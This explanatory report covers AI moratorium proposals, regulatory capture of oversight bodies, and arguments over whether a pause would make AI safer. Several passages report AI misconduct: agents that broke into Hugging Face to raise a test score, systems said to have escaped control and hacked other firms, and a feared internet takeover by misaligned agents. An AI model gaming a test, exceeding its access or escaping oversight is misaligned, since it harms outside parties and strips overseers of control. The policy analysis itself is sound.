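# Moratoria on advanced technology and the capture of oversight bodies by opponents

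## What is a moratorium, and what does it mean for opponents to capture an oversight body?

A moratorium is a temporary halt to a defined activity. It ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. Scientists and governments have called for or imposed moratoria on editing the genes of human embryos, on transplants from animals to people and on genetic research in particular communities. Some people now want a moratorium on developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They usually argue that developers of a powerful technology should pause until they can show that it is safe.

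An oversight body then generally judges whether the developers have shown it. This body is a regulator, review board or advisory committee whose approval or advice determines whether an activity may go ahead. Supporters of a technology fear that people who want it stopped regardless of the evidence will come to dominate such a body, so that a temporary halt never ends. Others fear that the firms under supervision will dominate it, and that the halt will end too early or not be enforced. Scholars of regulation call both "capture", although they have written far more about capture by firms.

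### Moratorium and ban

Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, define a moratorium as the temporary suspension of an activity that the rules otherwise permit, and they conclude that a permanent or open-ended moratorium makes no sense. (Germline editing changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos in a way that later generations inherit.) A ban, by contrast, is a prohibition with no planned end. Professional guidelines sometimes make the same distinction. According to *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis*, the International Society for Stem Cell Research in 2021 split its category of prohibited research into activities that are "currently not permitted" and activities that are prohibited outright.

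Everyday usage is looser, and a moratorium can be called a ban. In *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (2019), Lander, Baylis and other scientists and ethicists called for a global moratorium on using germline editing to make children, and said explicitly that they did not mean a permanent ban. One news article on the proposal was still headlined *New call to ban gene edited babies divides biologists* (2019), although the article explained that the group had a fixed period of perhaps five years in mind.

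In American politics, "AI moratorium" has also meant a proposed ten-year halt on state laws that regulate AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike that proposal from a tax and budget bill on 1 July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the main federal attempts to override state AI laws since then have been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

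### Forms a moratorium can take

The lightest form of moratorium is a voluntary agreement among researchers. In January 2015, eighteen people, most of them biologists, met in Napa, California, to discuss the new gene-editing tool CRISPR. Two papers followed that spring, in *Nature* and *Science*, and both asked scientists to refrain from germline editing in patients, as *Trust in Science* recounts. Such agreements need no legislation and can spread quickly between countries, but researchers are free to ignore them. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that children had been born from embryos he had edited.

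A government can go further and withdraw public money. This stops university laboratories that depend on grants but not privately funded work, so it has little effect in fields that companies fund.

A statute binds everyone in a country and courts can enforce it, but it is rigid. Kaan and colleagues warn that repealing or updating a law on a subject that divides a legislature may prove as hard as passing it, so a moratorium based on early science can remain in force after the science has changed. Statutes can also be unclear. Kaan and colleagues cite a survey of 18 countries which found that most forbade clinical germline editing, but that some of the prohibitions had exceptions and other rules were too vague to guide anyone. National laws also leave researchers free to move to a more permissive country.

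A treaty can only partly solve that last problem, because states that dislike the terms can stay out and most that join can later withdraw. Kaan and colleagues add that negotiation and ratification may take so long that the science moves on before the treaty takes effect.

The remaining form is the de facto moratorium, a halt that no one has formally declared. Suppose a law allows an experiment only with a licence, but the licensing committee has no members, has no budget, or asks for data that applicants could collect only by doing the experiment. This stops the experiment as effectively as a ban by the legislature would, but there is no announcement to contest and no expiry date.

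### Why the exit condition matters

An exit condition states what must happen, and who must agree, before a moratorium ends. It largely determines which side has to make its case. If a legislature halts an activity for five years, the halt lapses unless those who want to prolong it win a vote. If the halt lasts until a committee certifies that the activity is safe, it continues until researchers persuade the committee. Much of the fight between the two sides is therefore over what happens if the oversight body makes no decision.

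The 2019 proposal on germline editing called for a fixed period with no clinical use at all. After that, each country would keep the right to decide for itself, but would promise to approve a particular use only after meeting the conditions listed in *Genome editing with the CRISPR-Cas system*: public notice, international discussion, a transparent evaluation of whether the use is justified, and broad agreement within its own society that it is appropriate.

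Some of these conditions are much harder to satisfy than others. A government can give public notice whenever it likes, and an evaluation can finish, but nobody can produce a social consensus on demand, and people may disagree about whether one exists. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* reports that the organisers of a 2015 international summit had set a similar test, under which heritable editing should not proceed until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy and a consensus in favour had formed. Kaan and colleagues object to "broad societal consensus" as a standard because much of the world has no practical way to take part in forming one.

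The wording of a moratorium's exit condition can determine whether the moratorium ends. *Perspectives on Genetic Research* reports a survey about the Navajo Nation's moratorium on genetic research, in which 36% of respondents said it should end, 18% said it should not and 46% were not sure. On those figures, the moratorium would have stayed in place if ending it required majority support, but would have ended if the condition was only that no majority opposed ending it.

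When lifting a moratorium depends on a judgement, whoever makes that judgement has power over how long the moratorium lasts. If that person or committee will not accept any evidence as sufficient, the moratorium becomes a ban that no legislature voted for. Opponents of the technology could therefore bring about such a ban by capturing the oversight body.

### What oversight bodies do

Some oversight bodies issue licences that scientists must have before they begin work. In many countries, the licensing system for fertility treatment already governs germline editing, directly or indirectly. Review boards assess projects one at a time, and some projects need more scrutiny than others. The 2021 stem cell guidelines exempt some work, ask scientists only to report other work, and require a specialised review for the more sensitive kinds.

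Advisory committees only recommend, so influencing one may not change the decision. In Australia, a working party of the National Health and Medical Research Council, the country's medical research authority, proposed a national committee to oversee xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal cells or organs into people. It also proposed an "extremely cautious" go-ahead for trials of animal cell therapies and of animal therapies outside the body. The council rejected both proposals and announced that there should be no such trials for five years. According to *Islet Xeno/transplantation and the risk of contagion*, the council explained in March 2005 that the risk of animal viruses spreading to patients and the wider community remained unresolved, and that early trials were unlikely to benefit participants much.

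### Defining capture

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study of industry influence on American AI policy, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, a bad policy that firms did not influence is not capture, and neither is successful lobbying for a policy that benefits the public. They also consider some industry participation desirable, since firms often know things about the technology that regulators do not.

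Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture more strictly. Regulation must move away from the public interest "consistently or repeatedly", through the intent and action of the industry itself. They refer to industry for convenience, and accept in a note that other groups can capture a regulator too, such as labour unions or activists who value safety or the environment more highly than the public does. Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, also acknowledges capture by non-governmental organisations, but notes that most case studies concern firms.

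Replacing "industry" with "opponents" in these definitions is not quite enough. A firm's private interest is fairly easy to identify, because it wants to make money. Opponents of a technology often gain nothing financially from stopping it, and they will say that stopping it is in the public interest. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether they are right. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation alone.

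Daniel Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests a more modest yardstick: the purposes found in statutes that the legislature has passed and that the courts, where someone has challenged them, have upheld. An observer can then ask whether a body is doing what the law set it up to do, without first deciding whether the technology is good for humanity. On that basis, a claim that opponents have captured an oversight body needs to establish three things:

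1. The body has a legal purpose, such as protecting patients or preventing accidents, and stopping the activity for its own sake is not part of it.
2. People who had committed themselves in advance to stopping the activity influenced the body, and there is evidence of this beyond their having a motive.
3. The body has repeatedly made decisions that its legal purpose does not explain.

The words "in advance" matter in the second part because a toxicologist who votes against a trial after reading the data is exercising judgement, even if she votes against most trials. The concern is people who would give the same answer whatever the data showed, and a useful sign is whether they can name any finding that would change their minds. Their influence must also have affected policy, and Carpenter and Moss require it to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. This standard is hard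 to meet. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry into the American airline business, probably the closest thing to a fully demonstrated case of capture in the United States, but they find proof of industry intent and action elusive even there.

Close contact with an interested group does little by itself to prove that an oversight body has been captured. Reiss describes a programme in which the US aviation regulator waived penalties for airlines and staff who reported their own safety problems. The programme brought in roughly 900,000 reports, containing information the regulator could not have got any other way, though a cynic could call it capture. A review board that regularly hears from a technology's critics may likewise be learning something from them.

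Slow or clumsy regulation does not meet the third part. Carpenter makes this point about industry, arguing that rules that cost more than they are worth may be unwise but are not captured for that reason alone. Stronger signs of capture would be a board rejecting applications that meet its own published criteria, or adding a new criterion each time an applicant meets the old ones.

### Refusals that are not capture

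Without all three parts, almost any refusal could pass for capture. The Australian council, for example, overruled its own advisers and stopped a line of research for five years, which might look suspicious to a researcher in the field. But it is a health authority's job to weigh the danger of releasing an animal virus into the population. A regulator should refuse dangerous projects, and it may reasonably refuse one whose danger is uncertain.

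Elected governments have even more latitude. A parliament may ban a type of embryo research because most voters think it is wrong, without claiming it is unsafe, and a licensing body that then rejects applications is obeying the law. The case is different if parliament told the body to consider only safety and its members reject applications on moral grounds while citing safety. Carpenter and Moss similarly think that deregulation voters have endorsed through elections is less likely to count as industry capture than deregulation an agency starts on its own.

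Judging capture by a body's legal purpose has two weaknesses. Under some statutes, a body must consider "ethics" or "the public interest" in general terms, and nearly any refusal will fit a mandate that broad. An interest group may also have shaped the statute. Carpenter and Moss count that as capture, but a test based on the statute will miss it. They concede that their own strict standard may miss some real cases, and accept this because they believe false diagnoses are far more common.

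They also treat capture as a matter of degree. They call it weak when special influence reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would do better to abolish or replace the arrangement. A review board that a few determined opponents have made slower and more grudging may still be worth keeping.

The accusation is easy to make and hard to answer. Reiss calls "capture" a "discussion ender", because people who hear that an agency is captured assume its decisions are bad. *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application* notes that scholars have looked for an objective way to identify capture without finding one. A company that loses a licence has a reason to blame activists on the committee, just as campaigners have a reason to blame the company when the licence is granted. Both should have to meet the same standard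 of proof. Only the second part of the test changes for industry capture, where the evidence must show influence by the firms that the body oversees.

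## What moratoria on advanced AI have been proposed, and how would each one end?

Most of the moratoria on advanced AI proposed since 2023 are clear about what they would stop. They are vaguer about who would enforce them and what would end them, and vaguest about who would decide that the condition for ending them had been met.

### Two open letters

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and business leaders signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. They asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", according to the passage quoted in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). If the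 laboratories did not act quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

No major laboratory stopped development, and no government stepped in. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, now heads xAI, which builds frontier models. The letter set a minimum length for the pause but no test for resuming, so a laboratory that joined could have decided for itself when it had paused long enough.

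The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most or all kinds of thinking. The prohibition would end when two conditions were met, rather than after six months: "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and keep control of the result, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI.

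The signatories named nobody to enforce the prohibition or to judge whether the conditions hold. They wrote that the prohibition should be "not lifted before" the conditions hold, but not that it must be lifted once they do. A government could therefore accept that scientists agreed and the public approved, and still keep the prohibition without contradicting the statement.

Scientific consensus is a difficult test when the field is divided. The researchers who know the most advanced systems best often work for the companies that build them, and many outside researchers have already taken public positions. Whoever chose which scientists to count would largely determine the answer. A "broad" consensus allows some dissent, but a committed minority could argue for years that too much remained.

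Public buy-in is easier to measure, though the result depends on the question. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% wanted developers either to wait until they could prove superhuman AI safe and controllable, or never to build it. This is substantial support for starting a prohibition, but it is less informative about ending one, because the 64% includes people who would reject the technology even with that proof. Only the others could ever support lifting the prohibition.

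### A treaty, and a request for the means to slow down

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, as well as research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Because the two countries do not trust each other, members would track AI chips and check what their owners use them for.

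The halt would last until AI development could proceed without the dangers that prompted it. No date or score is attached to this condition, so the member governments would have to judge the risk themselves or appoint someone who could. If lifting the limits required both Washington and Beijing to agree, either could prolong the halt for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a fear of falling behind once the race resumed. Either could also end the halt in practice by withdrawing. The researchers concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

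In July 2026, employees of AI laboratories made a more modest request in a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked for the tools to slow AI development but not for a slowdown itself, so their proposal needs no exit condition.

### The data centre bill

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214). It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, including projects already under way. The bill would limit the growth of computing power but not its use, so companies could keep running existing data centres and training models in them.

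A facility counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models at scale. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or server racks that can each take 20 kilowatts. The second test does not require any AI use, so it could cover a large computing centre that does other work.

The Secretary of Energy would enforce the halt. The secretary could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fines or prison terms. The secretary would also publish quarterly reports on each data centre's water and energy use, emissions, noise, jobs and wages.

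To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that meet a long list of demands:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective.
- Policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and AI companies share their wealth with the public.
- New data centres do not raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment.
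- Affected communities can approve or reject a data centre.
- New data centres receive no government subsidy and create union jobs at prevailing wages.

One of those laws must also expressly terminate the moratorium. Meeting the other demands would not end it automatically.

Only the first demand is mainly about whether AI is safe. Under this bill, Congress could keep the moratorium because of electricity prices or union labour even if it were fully satisfied that AI was safe. Opponents of AI might welcome that, but it would not be capture, because the law's stated purpose would include protecting workers and consumers. Such a broad list of demands makes it harder to end the moratorium and harder to accuse anyone of abusing it.

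No agency could lift this moratorium, so neither companies nor campaigners could end or extend it by gaining control of a committee. They would have to influence Congress. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to reach a final vote, so 41 senators could keep the moratorium in place by blocking a repeal. But one Congress cannot bind the next, and a later majority with enough votes could repeal the moratorium even if none of the listed demands had been met. The demands are therefore closer to an opening position in a negotiation than to a legal test.

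The bill also contains an export ban, which would remain in force even if the American moratorium were lifted. The Secretary of Commerce would have to block shipments of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI use to any country without comparable laws. According to the sponsors' summary, *Section by Section*, those laws would have to protect humanity from the risks of AI and protect workers and the environment. Each country would regain access once its legislature passed such laws.

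### The superintelligence bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a broader bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

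The sponsors presented the bill partly as a way to hold companies to their own promises. In the press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they point out that Meta had said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their systems outgrew the available safeguards. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. Each promise was a small-scale moratorium that the company would enforce on itself and end when it chose. Sanders and Casar argue that none of the three did anything meaningful to honour these promises, even after AI systems at all three companies had escaped human control and hacked into other firms.

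#### The permanent ban

The definition of superintelligence appears to have shifted between the announcement and the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's September summary, included any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the text introduced three weeks later as covering systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions also cover systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The difference matters because a model could match people at many tasks well before it surpassed them at most.

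A second prohibition in the bill may have more effect. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Of the six such traits, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) adds the capacity to hack into computers by getting around restrictions and "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

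Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would outlaw models already in use. It quotes Sanders and Casar, who said when they introduced the bill that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If so, those models already have a trait the bill forbids. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and according to the sponsors' summary, the new regulator would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model after removing the trait. That is plausible for a narrow skill, but it is hard to see how a company could remove the ability to speed up AI research from a model that is good at programming and mathematics.

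For violations, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". They compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Reason, the criminal penalties would apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations.

#### The pause and how it ends

Stan reports that the pause would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. That threshold is ten times the limit in the draft treaty, but outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the pause would still cover models like those that worried the signatories in 2023.

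The moratorium would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. It would have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment.

This exit condition depends on several political decisions. Congress would have to fund the department, the president would have to nominate a secretary, and the Senate would have to confirm the nominee before the department could finish its rules. Both parts of the condition are also open to dispute. Large agencies nearly always have vacancies, and companies, campaigners and courts may disagree about whether a rule is clear.

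A president who wanted AI stopped could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who wanted development to resume could quickly appoint sympathetic officials and publish minimal rules. The pause would continue if nobody acted, which favours AI's opponents. This default would also give AI companies an unusual reason to want their regulator well funded, at least until the pause ended.

The prohibition on the six traits, however, has no end date. On Reason's reading of the bill, most frontier development could therefore remain illegal after the pause expired. A charter would be of little use to a company whose best models each had at least one of the traits.

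#### The advisory board

An Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board would give the department "independent scientific and technical advice". In their summary, Sanders and Casar describe its members only as experts on artificial intelligence. The summary includes no appointment method, term length, or rule about members who own shares in AI companies or belong to campaign groups.

Because the field is so divided, those details would determine much of the advice. One president could fill the board with senior staff from the laboratories and another with researchers who think that nobody should build superintelligence, and both boards would consist of experts. But the board would only advise, while the department would write the rules and grant the charters, so anyone trying to control the outcome would gain more from influencing the choice of secretary.

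#### A narrower successor

In November 2026, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He called it an important priority for the new Congress and thought it might attract Republican votes. In the interview that Reason cites, the halt would last "until we have better control on the situation", a looser condition than any in the two bills. When asked how such a ban would work, Casar referred to the September bill, which, according to Reason, mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it.

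### Who supports and who rejects the proposals

President Donald Trump opposes such restrictions. At the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, he again rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He said the United States was winning an AI race against China and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

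Competition with China is one of the main arguments against a halt in the United States alone. Sanders responded by citing Ronald Reagan, who negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev despite being a fierce anti-communist. The bill would direct the government to seek an international ban, but the American pause would take effect without one. The same week, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a narrower agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

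The heads of several AI companies say they would accept a slowdown if others joined. According to the findings in the data centre bill, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. They give up little by saying this as long as nobody else has stopped. But their statements suggest that these companies might resist a reliable international agreement less than a national law. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry had objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an agreement abroad.

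Company leaders have also asked for more government involvement. Cappelletti lists Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk among the technology leaders at odds with Trump over oversight, and Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that technology chief executives were urging the United Nations to act. Supporting oversight is a much weaker position than supporting this bill, and the endorsements that Cappelletti found inside the companies came from employees. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and that nobody should take the gamble. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

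Some opponents reject the whole idea of stopping. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called banning advances in AI a "profound mistake" that would hold back medicine, science and productivity. A representative of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, criticized the March bill, telling the Washington Examiner that a moratorium would limit internet capacity and eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs (*Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*).

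Other critics share the sponsors' worries but object to the bill's design. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for some years, until there are much better ideas about regulating AI and aligning it with human aims. He opposes the September bill because its ban is permanent and unilateral. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

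In a 2026 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. That concern helps to explain why Sanders put electricity bills and local consent into a bill that also warns of human extinction. The poll does not show support for a moratorium, since someone can worry about a data centre's water use and still want it built on better terms.

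### Which exit conditions can anyone measure?

The six-month minimum in the 2023 letter is easy to measure. Officials could also count the new department's staff, check whether a data centre receives subsidies, and compare wages with the prevailing rate. They could measure electricity bills, although economists could disagree about how much of an increase a particular data centre caused. But none of these measurements shows that an AI system is safe. The conditions that address safety depend on somebody's judgement or consent, and none of the proposals includes a test that a model could pass to end the halt.

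| Proposal | What stops | Who enforces | What ends it | Who decides | Measurable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training above GPT-4's level | Laboratories, or governments if they fail to act | At least six months | Not stated | Yes, the minimum length |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Not stated | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Not stated | Public opinion partly; consensus hardly |
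| Draft treaty, November 2025 | Training above 10^24 operations; dangerous research | Member states, by tracking chips | Development can proceed without the dangers | Ultimately, member governments | No; needs agreement between states |
| Data centre bill, March 2026 | Building and upgrading AI data centres | Secretary of Energy | New laws, one of which expressly ends the halt | Congress and the president | Some demands; the ending needs a vote |
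| Superintelligence bill, September 2026: pause | Work on systems at or above 10^25 operations | New department | Department fully staffed, with clear rules | In practice, the department, Congress and the president | Staffing yes; clarity of rules no |
| Superintelligence bill, September 2026: ban | Superintelligence and systems with precursor traits | New department and criminal courts | Nothing, short of repeal | Congress and the president | No exit condition |

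## Would a pause make AI safer?

People who want to pause frontier AI argue that developers are close to building systems they cannot control, and need time to learn how to control them. Their case rests on four claims:

1. Advanced AI could do harm that nobody could undo.
2. Methods for monitoring AI systems and for aligning them (making them pursue the goals their developers intend) lag behind what the systems can do.
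3. With more time, those methods could catch up.
4. If governments wait, they may lose the ability to stop AI development later.

The case depends on all four. If developers could repair every mistake, for example, it would make more sense to release AI systems and fix problems as they appeared, as companies do with most software.

### The case for buying time

The permanent harms that supporters of a pause fear most are human extinction and a lasting loss of control over AI. A more mundane problem is that nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a dangerous model has been deleted. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the power to restrain AI, notes that the weights of the largest open models (the numbers that make up a trained model) take up about one terabyte. That fits on a portable hard drive, and developers routinely make many copies during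 training. A company that deleted a model could still be unable to convince a rival government that it had.

Evidence grew during 2026 that safety methods are lagging. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The damage was small, but Amodei worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

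Capabilities are also improving faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* when explaining why they now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

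The claim that time would help is the least certain of the four. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Nobody has a reliable way to determine how long the work would take, and the answer matters a great deal because the United States might be able to pause for a year without losing its lead, but not for ten.

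### How governments could lose the ability to stop

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes a plan that adopts the limit on training runs from the institute's draft treaty and concentrates AI chips in data centres that governments could monitor. Barnett lists 15 developments that could undermine this plan and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse.

One danger is the spread of hardware. Relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, and a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips, so governments could still find most of the chips. But smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading them more widely. Even if governments tracked the great majority, the rest could be enough for a dangerous training run.

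Better algorithms are harder to reverse, since nobody can confiscate a published method. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^24 in about two years at the slowest rate, or in about seven months at the fastest. Governments would have to keep lowering their limit on computation and watching smaller clusters of chips. If a single consumer chip were ever enough to train a restricted model, the limit would be useless. Researchers are also learning to spread one training run across many small sites, each of which could fall below the size that inspectors check.

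Releasing a dangerous model would do the most to undermine a later halt. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Governments would therefore have to watch almost everywhere to stop people from running a leaked model, rather than just the limited number of large sites where one could be trained. A model able to automate AI research could also undermine a halt, even if its developer kept it private, because it could find better algorithms without any large training run.

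A pause could also become politically impossible. Businesses and armed forces may come to depend on AI, and AI companies will have more money to lobby against restrictions.

Barnett sees no clear sign that would warn governments before it was too late, and so advises them to act early by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing monitoring tools, requiring companies to report capabilities and talking to China. None of these steps would halt AI development, so the argument supports preparing for a pause more directly than starting one. It becomes an argument for pausing now only if someone is about to train a model that would make later restraint unworkable. If the forecasts for 2027 are right, governments have little time between preparing for a pause and needing to start one.

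### Would China carry on?

The most common objection to a pause is that rivals would continue. The 1,386 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* accept that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants development to slow down but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

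The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies that the United States could stop for a while without losing its lead. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the United States is about four to eight months ahead in raw capabilities, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms. The United States could resume if China came close to overtaking it. Racing may also protect the lead less than it seems to, since American companies cannot yet keep a determined government from stealing their models.

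This reply works for a pause of up to about a year. A longer pause would require China to stop too, and many critics assume China never would, because each country gains by racing regardless of what the other does.

### When stopping serves a country's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, test that assumption with game theory. Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each must choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. The outcomes have these payoffs:

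- A state that wins safely receives 1.
- A state whose rival wins safely receives 1 − W. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing costs nothing) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- If the winner loses control of its system, both states receive −C. C can be greater than 1, since extinction would be worse than victory is good.

A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control, while a pausing state that wins has none. Racing improves a state's chance of beating a rival that pauses, by an amount that depends on σ, the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When σ is small, a slight advantage in speed is nearly decisive.

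A state does better by pausing, provided that its rival also pauses, when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

Here q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. A state does better by pausing even while its rival races when

C ≥ (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1

Suppose the states are equally capable (q = 0.5), the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1. The two thresholds are then about 1.6 and 8.9. If C is below 1.6, both states race, even though both may fear the result. If C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, each state wants to do what the other does, so a joint pause and a race are both stable, and which one occurs depends on trust.

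When one state is ahead, the two states pause at different values of C. With the same W and σ, a frontrunner that has an 88% chance of winning an even contest will pause once C reaches about 1.4, even if the laggard does not. The laggard will keep racing against it until C reaches about 3.6, because racing is its best hope of catching up. If the United States is ahead, the model implies that China would be harder to persuade to pause.

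Pausing becomes more attractive when winning matters less. If W falls from 1 to 0.7 for two equal states, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. A credible promise to share the benefits of AI could therefore make a moratorium easier to agree on. Trump's view that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" amounts to setting W at 1. Greater uncertainty also makes pausing more attractive. With W at 1, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

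The model is a counterexample to the claim that racing is always the rational choice. It is much weaker evidence that a pause would work, because it assumes that pausing removes the danger completely. A state that pauses in the model can still win, so "pause" here is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to an indefinite halt. The game also has only one round and two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

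Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would raise C as states perceive it. Much of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, including open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. Trump's later speeches are evidence against this trend, though Amodei credits the White House with recent steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Even so, Roussel and colleagues conclude that competition still dominates.

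### What inspectors could and could not see

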